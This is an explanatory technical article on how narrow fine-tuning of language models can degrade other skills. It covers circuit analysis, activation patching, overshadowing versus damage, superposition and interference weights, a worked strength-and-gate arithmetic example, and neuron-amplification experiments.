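# Why fine-tuning a language model on one task can make it worse at others: strengthened circuits that respond to the wrong inputs

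## What fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a skill, a style or a rule to follow. The effects can extend beyond those examples. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models to refuse one of two copying tasks, and some of the models began to refuse the other task too.

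These side effects are most puzzling after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data from one task, topic or style. The fine-tuned model may do worse than the base model (the model before fine-tuning), or behave oddly, on tasks that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. One explanation is interference between pathways, where a pathway is any route from input to output that pushes the model towards a particular kind of answer. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens one pathway without also making it stay inactive on inputs meant for other tasks. That pathway then affects the output more than the one that should have handled those inputs.

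### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher number means a likelier continuation. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

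The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Because probabilities sum to one, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits don't change.

The language models discussed here are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token at that position and then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward block. An attention head brings in information from other positions. Some of its weights determine which tokens it attends to, and others determine what it copies from them. An MLP block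 is made of many simple units called neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. Each head and MLP block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can estimate how much of a given logit came from each component.

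### Circuits, and how to test for one

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output feeds into the second. A circuit is a part of this graph that is sufficient to perform the task.

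A much-studied circuit in GPT-2-small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that occurs only once. As Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) describe in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, some heads detect that "Mark" has already appeared, and others use this information to steer attention away from "Mark". "Name mover" heads then attend to "Rebecca" and raise its logit, while a few "negative" name movers lower it.

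Calling something a circuit is a causal claim, so it needs to be tested by experiment. In an ablation experiment, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and check what the model can no longer do. The average is often the better choice. If a head passes on a name, for example, its average output still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. A drop in accuracy shows that the model depended on the component. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because GPT-2-small has backup heads that start copying the name when researchers ablate the usual ones.

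Activation patching works with two inputs that call for different answers. The experimenter saves a component's output on one input and copies it into the model's run on the other. If the answer changes to match, the component carried the information that decided it. Bruijns and colleagues express the effect as a fraction:

recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

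A value of 0 means that the copied activation did nothing, and 1 that it restored full performance.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used patching to study models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they copied the outputs of eight attention heads from the run without the hint into the run with it. This reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Patching eight randomly chosen heads reversed at most 8%, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing that many heads.

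Patching also works between two models on the same input. That makes it useful for finding out what a round of fine-tuning altered.

### Wrappers, amplification and rewiring

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning mostly leaves existing abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. In their main experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right number by counting the a's and adding one. When b had been rare in the original training, the models took this shortcut, and their accuracy at counting a's collapsed. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's but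 lowered their accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could still recover the old count from the intermediate layers.

The researchers repeated part of the work on models trained to write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. After only 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 44% to 88% of the stories, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 31% for a control model whose original training included no twists. This comparison is somewhat weaker than it looks because some of the fine-tuned models had never really stopped writing twists.

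The wrapper claim may not apply widely, because the experimenters planted the shortcut themselves and a shallow change was enough to exploit it. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The old ability survived well at a hundredth of the original rate, but the probe recovered less of it when the rate was a tenth of the original and the ability was only loosely suited to the new task.

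Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-small on a skill it already had. They trained it on 6,360 indirect-object sentences for up to 100 epochs (full passes through the data) and measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name. The difference was 3.55 in the base model, 6.32 after one epoch and 26.83 after 100. The model's odds of choosing the right name over the repeated one therefore rose from about 35 to 1 to more than 400 billion to 1.

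Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism rather than creating a new one, a process they call circuit amplification. The existing name mover heads wrote more strongly to the residual stream, a backup head became a regular name mover, and some other heads began doing the same jobs. After 100 epochs, these additional heads contributed only 0.41 of the circuit's logit difference of 26.65, and the original components supplied the rest. Even the heads that lower the correct name's logit became stronger.

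Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that training on such a task can do little except amplify what the model already does, because GPT-2 gets about 98% of these sentences right before training. They chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their models initially did badly on. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, solved 18.3% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning, and 79.2% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

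Most of their runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, LoRA at rank 32 trained 1.75% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and did slightly better on four of the five tasks.

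Wang and colleagues extracted circuits by scoring every edge with a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the output and keeping the top 5%. They repeated this at successive points in training. The nodes stayed much the same, but edges entered and left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes, mainly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit by reconnecting old parts, and they say this contradicts the indirect-object study.

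The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Chhabra and colleagues worked out by hand what each head does, whereas Wang and colleagues counted which edges passed a cutoff. An edge can fall below the cutoff merely because others became stronger, and a node that leaves the circuit takes all its edges with it, so some of the excess of edge changes over node changes comes from the counting method. The edge changes are still informative. When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers with the most edge changes, accuracy on the addition and subtraction problems reached 82.7%, against 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. Most likely, fine-tuning strengthens the existing circuit in a model that can already do the task, but has to connect components differently in a model that can't.

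Gupta and colleagues add evidence from larger models of a change that would not show up in a list of components or a measure of their strength. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the model then gave in to misleading hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads they had identified in Meta's chat version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

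Base models already followed hints in plain text, so the tuning had brought an existing circuit into use in a new format. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a finished chat model. This barely changed the chat model's behaviour, so the difference between the two models must lie largely outside those weights, perhaps in the signals that reach the heads. The finding holds for multiple-choice questions, but the same circuit plays only a modest part in free-form answers.

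### Outcompeted or damaged

If fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit, reconnect it or bring it into use on new inputs, an old skill can fail for different reasons. One is overshadowing, where the components that carried out the skill are intact but another pathway has a stronger effect on the output. Another is damage, where training has changed the components themselves so that they no longer carry out the skill. Weakening the other pathway fixes overshadowing but not damage.

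A test score cannot show whether fine-tuning strengthened a wrong answer or damaged the components that produce the right one. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so both changes can have the same effect. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 3 and its only rival has a logit of 1, which gives the right answer 88% of the probability. If fine-tuning raises the rival to 5, that share falls to 12%. It also falls to 12% if fine-tuning leaves the rival at 1 but damages the old components, so that the right answer drops to −1. An experimenter who can switch off or subtract the strengthened pathway can distinguish the two cases with this removal test, because the old answer comes back only if its own pathway still works.

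Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show that a model can do badly on questions whose answers it still stores. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and it scored close to 100% on the other half. The same test at the end of fine-tuning gave 96%. The retraining did not contain the answers to the tested questions, so the model must have kept them during fine-tuning.

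Quick relearning by itself is weak evidence that fine-tuning left a skill intact. Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five epochs the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, and the name movers now raised the repeated name and lowered the correct one. Although the mechanism was clearly damaged, a few epochs on correct sentences restored it. The fast recovery that Jain and colleagues report after retraining is therefore weaker evidence of an intact skill than their result from deleting a few neurons, which involved no retraining.

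A fact that a model still stores but fails to recall is not necessarily overshadowed, because something other than a rival might block access to it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, come closer to testing for overshadowing by removing the rival. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of older facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The researchers then took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its largest direction. This removed most of the collapse, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. In their smaller controlled models, the corresponding direction had pushed all the old facts together towards the new answers, which hid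 the old facts without erasing them. The slow decline remained after the subtraction. Palit and colleagues attribute it to separate changes in how the model represents each old fact, which build up as training goes on.

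## How a strengthened pathway can win on the wrong input

The example below reproduces overshadowing in a few lines of arithmetic with invented numbers. It also shows why ordinary training leads to overshadowing and what a removal test should find.

### Strength and gate

Suppose a language model chooses between three answers. Answer A is right on A-inputs, which belong to the task the model is about to be fine-tuned on. Answer B is right on B-inputs, which belong to an older task. The third is a background answer, such as a common word that is never badly out of place, and its logit is always 2.

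Pathway A pushes answer A, and pathway B pushes answer B. Each has a strength, which is how hard it pushes once it is active, and a gate, a number from 0 to 1 for how active it becomes on a given kind of input. The logit of its answer is the product of the two:

logit = strength × gate

| Pathway | Strength before fine-tuning | Gate on A-inputs | Gate on B-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
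| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Pathway A is almost half as active on B-inputs as on A-inputs, whereas a selective gate would be near zero on inputs meant for another task.

Before fine-tuning, the logits on an A-input are 2.25 for A, 0.8 for B and 2 for the background answer. The softmax function turns these into a 49.7% chance of the right answer. On a B-input the logits are 1, 3.6 and 2, which gives the right answer 78.4%. Now let fine-tuning raise the strength of pathway A and leave everything else alone:

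| Strength of A | Right answer on A-inputs | Right answer on B-inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| 6 | 95.8% | 66.5% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 37.1% |

At a strength of 10, pathway A contributes 10 × 0.4 = 4 to its answer on B-inputs. Pathway B still contributes 3.6, exactly as before, but that is no longer enough. Answer A overtakes answer B on B-inputs when

0.4 × (strength of A) > 0.9 × (strength of B)

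which means that A must be more than 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as strong as B. With B at 4, the threshold is 9. A more selective gate would leave much more room. If pathway A had a gate of 0.1 on B-inputs, it would have to be nine times as strong as B to win there.

Most of the improvement on A-inputs comes before A's strength reaches 6. Going from 6 to 10 raises the score on A-inputs by 4 points and lowers the score on B-inputs by 29, so anyone who watches only the tuned task will see almost no change while most of the harm occurs. Real fine-tuning can continue well past the useful point, as it did when Chhabra and colleagues kept training GPT-2-small on indirect-object sentences.

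### Why the training data don't correct it

For an A-example the loss is −log p_A, where p_A is the probability of answer A. Differentiating it with respect to the strength of pathway A gives

gradient on an A-example = −(1 − p_A) × (A's gate on A-inputs)

The minus sign means that a higher strength lowers the loss, so training raises the strength. Before fine-tuning, the push is 0.503 × 0.9 = 0.453. It shrinks to about 0.001 at a strength of 10 but never reaches zero, because no finite strength makes the answer certain.

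Pathway A's gate on B-inputs doesn't appear in this formula. The fine-tuning data contain no B-examples, so the loss is the same whether that gate is 0.4 or 0, and it doesn't penalize the pathway's effect on B-inputs as the strength grows.

Adding some B-examples changes this. On a B-example, any probability that goes to answer A is an error, and the gradient has the opposite sign:

gradient on a B-example = p_A × (A's gate on B-inputs)

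A small share of old data has a large effect on A's strength. Suppose that this strength has reached 10 and B-examples now make up 10% of the data. Answer A has a probability of 0.554 on B-inputs, so the B-examples pull the strength down with a force of 0.1 × 0.554 × 0.4 = 0.022. The A-examples push it up with a force of only about 0.001, because the model already gives their correct answer a probability close to 1.

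If only A's strength can change, the repair is incomplete, because the two forces balance at a strength of about 7.2, where the model answers 98.6% of A-inputs and 59.1% of B-inputs correctly. Lowering A's gate on B-inputs works better. A drop from 0.4 to 0.1 returns accuracy on B-inputs to its original 78.4%, even with A at a strength of 10, and doesn't reduce accuracy on A-inputs. B-examples push the gate down, and no A-example opposes them as long as the network can adjust its response to the two kinds of input separately.

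Trained models contain gates of this kind. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. One of its features, an internal signal for a particular pattern in the text, becomes strongly active only at line breaks, mostly within blocks of code. Other whitespace sends the feature about as much input through the attention heads as line breaks do, but the feature stays weak or inactive there because whitespace tokens also have strong negative weights to it, which raise the amount of attention input it needs. The model presumably learned those weights because its training text contained both line breaks and other whitespace. Training on line breaks alone would not have pushed the weights to become negative.

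### What removing the pathway reveals

In the example, when pathway A has a strength of 10, the right answer on B-inputs has a probability of 37.1%. The removal test switches off pathway A so that it contributes nothing. This brings the probability back to 81.4%, so the model still had the old skill after A was strengthened.

In a case of damage, by contrast, A stays at its original 2.5 and training cuts the strength of pathway B from 4 to 1. The right answer on B-inputs then has a probability of 19.6%, and switching off A raises it only to 22.7%. Most of the remaining probability goes to the background answer, which pathway B is now too weak to beat.

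The recovered score of 81.4% is higher than the 78.4% from before fine-tuning because pathway A took some probability from B even at its original strength. A fair comparison must also apply the same removal to the base model, which gives 81.4% too. Another option is to subtract only what fine-tuning added, by returning A's strength from 10 to 2.5, which gives exactly 78.4%. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest direction of the weight change, which is closer to this second option.

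Real fine-tuning will often produce a mixture of overshadowing and damage, and the example contains a small one. Pathway B has a gate of 0.2 on A-inputs, where its answer is wrong, so A-examples also push B's strength down. At the start, this push is about a twentieth as strong as the upward push on A. If ordinary gradient descent could change both strengths, B would fall to roughly 3.6 by the time A reached 10. The right answer on B-inputs would then have a probability of about 30%, and removing A would raise it to about 76%. Most of the loss would therefore be overshadowing, and the remaining gap of about 5 points between 76% and 81.4% would be damage.

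Removing a pathway gives less clear results in a real network because two pathways may share components. Ablating an attention head that serves both could make an intact skill look damaged, so it matters how precisely an experiment identifies the strengthened pathway. Later sections describe experiments on sequential instruction tuning and harmful advice that apply versions of this test to full-sized language models.

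### Why gates leak

The example assumes that pathway A responds to B-inputs. One reason to expect this in a trained network is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes as representing more features than there are dimensions. If each feature has its own direction in the model's internal vectors, a vector of 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature must overlap with existing ones, so activating one feature "looks like other features slightly activating".

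Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When the features were rarely active, a network with two dimensions stored five of them, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31, so activating one feature at full strength also activates each neighbour at 0.31. The arrangement is still useful because rare features seldom occur together, and the network can remove most of the unwanted activation by subtracting a small amount from each output and then setting negative values to zero.

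The same crowding affects the connections between features, as Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, aiming to reproduce each feature at the output. The ideal table of connections therefore has 100 ones on its diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. Twenty dimensions are too few to produce that table, so some of the entries that should be zero are not. They call these entries interference weights.

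To tell useful weights from interference, Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not have removed the interference. They describe all of this work as preliminary and say they have low confidence in it.

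Turner and colleagues then found interference weights in an actual language model. Their one-layer transformer has internal vectors of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation layers, so each logit is a sum of contributions from different paths. They replaced the MLP block with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, keeping track of the small error this introduced, and multiplied the matrices along every path. This gave about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits.

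In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention path pushes hardest toward "ely", and the MLP path toward "ATION". "E" wins because every path pushes it fairly hard, though none ranks it first. The model therefore has a strong connection to a wrong answer, which other paths reliably outweigh.

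Turner and colleagues scored each connection in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they delete it, so a harmful connection has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection of size w that leads from a source with activity s to output token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

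where p_j is the probability of token j. If other paths keep p_j near zero, even a large connection has almost no effect. The one from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but it was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from the same token.

The low probability also helps explain why the original training left that connection in place. As in the worked example, the push against a wrong answer is its probability times the gate, so training barely weakens the connection as long as other paths keep "utions" improbable. Fine-tuning could make such an error more probable by strengthening whatever feeds a connection of this kind, particularly if the new data contain none of the inputs on which the error would show. This claim about fine-tuning is an inference, because Turner and colleagues studied a fixed model.

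Their measurements suggest that interference weights are common but individually weak. Deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful, though some of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total benefit. The most effective connections were helpful.

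### Crowding and similarity

Larger models are crowded too. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models. They also cite a limit on how well any network can avoid overlap. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of at least

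√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For 50,000 vectors in 2,000 dimensions, this comes to 0.022, far below the gate of 0.4 in the worked example. With a gate of 0.022 on B-inputs, pathway A would need to be about 40 times as strong as B to win on them. The formula gives only a lower bound on the largest overlap, so particular pairs can overlap much more, and many small overlaps can add up. But crowding alone doesn't seem enough to explain why a pathway would respond to the wrong inputs almost half as much as to its own.

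Similarity between the tasks is a more likely source of large leaks. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) compared how well a model learned a concept alongside closely related concepts and alongside unrelated ones. The model did 18.5 percentage points worse with the related concepts. Related concepts also tend to share wording, which could have caused the difference, but relatedness in meaning still accounted for about 60% of it after controlling for wording. Removing the shared words made learning worse by 2.2 points.

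*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three explanations for why a model forgets old facts when it learns new ones. The behavioural explanation is that the model learns to produce an answer whether or not it knows one, which should harm all old facts about equally. The capacity explanation is that new facts displace old ones as storage fills up, so the losses should be widespread and grow with the number of facts. The structural explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones that have overlapping representations, so the losses should fall mainly on similar items. The paper concludes that overlap in meaning drives the interference. The strength-and-gate account also predicts losses mainly on similar items, as long as gates open wider on similar inputs. If a pathway were equally active on all inputs, the losses would be even, as the behavioural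 explanation predicts.

Similarity may also depend on how a model first learned the tasks. Bruijns and colleagues conclude from the copying experiments described below that tasks can interfere with each other more when they were learned together.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, make the cost of overlap explicit. They use a measure called allocated capacity, which is 1 when a feature has a direction to itself and lower when it shares one:

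C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Here φ_i is the vector for feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Two features of length 1 with an overlap of 0.4 each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.16) = 0.86. If fine-tuning makes one of them four times as long, the other's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 2.56) = 0.28, although its own vector hasn't changed. Later layers can't fully separate the two again, but shrinking the enlarged vector, which is the geometric counterpart of the removal test, restores the lost capacity.

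In the simple network that Masip and colleagues analyse, training does not change features that the new task never activates, because they receive no gradient. Forgetting is worst when the new task activates old features but uses them in a conflicting way. This would explain why, in earlier experiments, moderately similar tasks interfered with each other more than very similar or very different ones did.

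### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the worked example, the leak grows in proportion to A's strength. Real networks contain thresholds, which can hide a leak until it becomes large. In the pentagon, subtracting 0.31 from each output would be just enough to cancel the leak from a neighbour of normal strength. If fine-tuning then made that neighbour four times as strong, the leak would grow to 1.24, and 0.93 would remain after the subtraction. A side effect that was absent early in training could therefore appear suddenly.

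Normalisation can also weaken competing pathways. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP block, so a large contribution from one pathway shrinks everything else the block receives. If pathway A doubled the length of the vector, the signal that pathway B's later components depend on would reach them at half its former size. Pathway B would then contribute less even though its weights hadn't changed, and removing A would restore it. A final rescaling just before the logits multiplies them all by the same factor, which can make the model more or less confident but doesn't change which answer comes first.

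The largest simplification is that the gates stay fixed. A real gate depends on what earlier layers compute, and fine-tuning can change those layers too. If A-inputs and B-inputs share features, training that makes pathway A more active on A-inputs may also make it more active on B-inputs.

Changes to earlier layers can also damage the old pathway. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their simple network, it began to forget even tasks that shared no features with the new ones. Weight decay, a common training setting that slightly shrinks the weights at every step, can also weaken unused features.

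Masip and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on five tasks in turn and tracked the features that mattered most for each. In the penultimate layer, the old features mainly faded, while the overlap between features changed little. Rebuilding the final classifier to read the old features as before restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others. This looks more like damage than overshadowing, though they call the result preliminary because the experiment was so small.

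## Strengthening chosen neurons and circuits on purpose

Researchers can directly test the effects of strengthening by picking the components a model uses for one task, strengthening them, and measuring its performance on other tasks. Two such experiments targeted mathematics, with different results. Researchers reported worse poetry in one and almost no change on four general benchmarks in the other.

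### Multiplying 15 neurons

*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, 2026) used GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and 24 layers, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. The method multiplies the outputs of a few neurons while the model processes a text. It doesn't change any weights, so the model returns to its original state afterwards.

To find arithmetic neurons, Akhtar ran the model on arithmetic problems and on neutral descriptive sentences. The candidates were the neurons whose average activation rose most on the arithmetic. Akhtar then searched all 24 layers, seven neuron counts from 3 to 25 and 12 multipliers, for a total of 2,016 settings for each of 12 tasks. The tasks were arithmetic, poetry, code and logic, each at three levels of difficulty, and the score was the probability of the correct next token. Averaged over settings, arithmetic scores improved most with changes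 in layer 8 and poetry scores with changes in layer 21.

To test for interference, Akhtar multiplied 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 and measured the fluency of the model's poetry, which fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying the poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. Akhtar attributes this asymmetry to the order of the layers. A change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, including the ones that matter most for poetry, whereas the arithmetic is already done by layer 21.

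The lost fluency can't be damage, because no weight changed. If the result holds, extra strength alone can harm an unrelated task. But the measurement is hard to interpret, because fluency isn't one of the four metrics Akhtar defines. It can't simply be the probability of the correct token on all the poetry tasks, because on the two harder ones that probability started at 6.6% and 6.3%, too low to fall by 8 points. Akhtar also writes earlier in the paper that the same intervention in layer 8 has almost no effect on poetry or code.

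The test also lacks a control with 15 randomly chosen neurons. In a pilot on GPT-2-small, doubling every neuron in layer 1 improved arithmetic by 15.3%, so even untargeted amplification can change performance. It also made the model more confident in answers that were already wrong. The gains from targeted amplification were small in absolute terms. The best setting for the easiest arithmetic task raised the probability of the right token from 2.6% to 3.3%.

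### Updating only the components behind correct reasoning

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, changed the weights themselves, but only in components they had first linked to correct reasoning. They used four chat models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from 100 templates.

The first step is to find the token at which a solution goes wrong. The model solves each problem once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. It then solves the problem again with some randomness, repeating this until one of the two solutions is right and the other is wrong. In one problem about absent pupils, both solutions contain the words "6 girls were absent, but". The right one continues with "the" and the wrong one with "no".

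The first difference between two solutions may not affect the answer. For example, it may be a comma in place of a full stop. Prakash and colleagues therefore also used a branching method, in which the model greedily completed longer and longer beginnings of the randomly sampled solution. The pivotal token was the first added token that switched the final answer between right and wrong. Each training example consisted of the text before that token, the token that leads to the right answer and the one that leads to the wrong answer.

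The second step looks for components that favour the right token. Every MLP neuron and every query, key and value head (the parts of attention that control where the model looks and what it copies) gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output by 1 + m. A value of 1 therefore doubles the output. The researchers trained the mask values, with the model's weights fixed, to minimize

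loss = −(logit of right token − logit of wrong token) + λ × (sum of mask values)

The first part of the objective favors doubling a component if this helps the correct token score higher than the others. The second part adds a penalty for every component included, and λ sets the size of that penalty. On the branching data, the mask selected between 0.17% and 1.59% of the components, depending on the model.

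In the third step, the researchers trained only the selected components for up to 50 steps to widen the gap between the two logits, and kept the version that did best on separate validation problems. They also ran the same training without the mask, so every component could change. They compared both methods with LoRA fine-tuning on the benchmark's ordinary training problems.

The table shows the change in mathematics accuracy in percentage points. Results for the first two methods use the branching data. The figure in brackets is the worst change on four other measures: humanities and science questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test; TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz; and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

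| Model | Selected components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +7.4 (−0.3) | +6.8 (−0.3) | +4.3 (−0.1) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +11.4 (0.0) | +12.1 (+0.3) | +16.8 (−2.0) |
| OLMo 2 13B | +4.4 (−0.6) | +4.2 (−0.5) | +5.5 (+0.1) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +5.5 (−0.1) | +6.7 (−0.6) | +0.7 (−0.3) |

The smaller Gemma model, for example, went from 41.1% to 52.5% on mathematics without scoring lower on any of the other four measures. But training all the components gave similar gains with similarly small side effects, so the selection doesn't explain why the other scores held up. Selection made a clear difference in one case, when the simpler first-difference data was used. Training every component of Gemma 2 9B on that data lowered its TriviaQA score by 4.0 points, while training only the selected ones lowered it by 0.4.

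The word "amplification" describes the second step better than the third. Doubling a component's output strengthens it, but the gradient training in the third step can change the chosen weights in any direction that widens the gap between the two tokens. The final models may therefore contain some redirected components as well as stronger ones.

### Position in the network

The two experiments suggest that strengthening a pathway can interfere with another task but doesn't always. They differ in so many ways that comparing them isn't enough to explain why only one showed interference.

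Akhtar's explanation based on layer order is only partly convincing. Layer 21 can't change what earlier layers have computed at the current position, but its output still contributes to the logits. A strong late pathway could therefore give another token a higher logit than the correct answer, even if the earlier layers did the arithmetic correctly.

Akhtar's own work on sentiment shows that a few neurons in layer 21 can determine a model's answer. When GPT-2 Medium had to label reviews as positive or negative, multiplying ten neurons in that layer by 12 raised its accuracy on 66 uncertain reviews from 34.8% to 93.9%. Akhtar used the correct label to decide which neurons to amplify, so the model hadn't become better at judging reviews.

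The interference test also changed the layer and the task together, because it amplified arithmetic neurons only in layer 8 and poetry neurons only in layer 21. Amplifying arithmetic neurons in a late layer would help separate the two effects. Layer 22 is an obvious choice, since it gave the best single setting for medium-difficulty arithmetic. If poetry still suffered, layer 8's position couldn't be the main cause of the interference.

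Evidence from other models suggests that changes to early layers can be harmless. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for mathematics but not for other tasks. They scored each weight by its absolute size times the size of the activations it receives, then kept the highest-scoring weights for mathematics, except those that also scored highly on a reading or general-knowledge test. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, these weights were spread roughly evenly across the layers. They then multiplied weights chosen this way by 1.1, or by 1.01 in their largest model. Across five models, this raised scores on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, by 4% to 17% without harming reading comprehension or general knowledge.

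A disturbance can probably spread further if it starts early in the network, since it reaches more components. Whether strengthening causes a disturbance at all depends on how active the strengthened parts are on the other task's inputs and how much stronger they have become.

### Selectivity and size

Multiplying a neuron's output raises its strength but leaves its gate as it was, in the terms of the strength-and-gate model. The effect on any input is

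extra output = (multiplier − 1) × original activation

If a neuron's activation is 2 on arithmetic and 0.1 on poetry, multiplying it by 2.5 adds 3 on arithmetic but only 0.15 on poetry. Multiplying an activation of zero adds nothing, so the poetry neurons in layer 21 may have left arithmetic unchanged because they were inactive on it.

Akhtar's selection method compared arithmetic only with neutral sentences, so it could pick a neuron that responds to both arithmetic and poetry, as long as the neuron responds less to plain description. The same problem appeared in the sentiment work, where the neurons the method picked for positive and negative reviews overlapped by 53%. Comparing positive reviews directly with negative ones gave two sets with no overlap.

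Prakash and colleagues trained a sparse mask, but it isn't selective in this sense either, because its loss rewards components that help with mathematics and doesn't penalize those that other tasks also need. Christ and colleagues did filter out shared weights. A later section covers a related idea, freezing shared components during fine-tuning.

Their results suggest that the choice of weights matters mainly when the change is large. When they scaled weights by 1% or 10%, reading and general knowledge stayed intact whichever weights they chose, including random ones and mathematics weights they hadn't filtered. Deleting the filtered mathematics weights, by setting them to zero, destroyed mathematical ability and lowered the other scores about as much as deleting random weights did. Deleting the unfiltered ones destroyed performance on everything. Deletion shows which weights other tasks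 rely on, but not what those weights would do if they became too strong.

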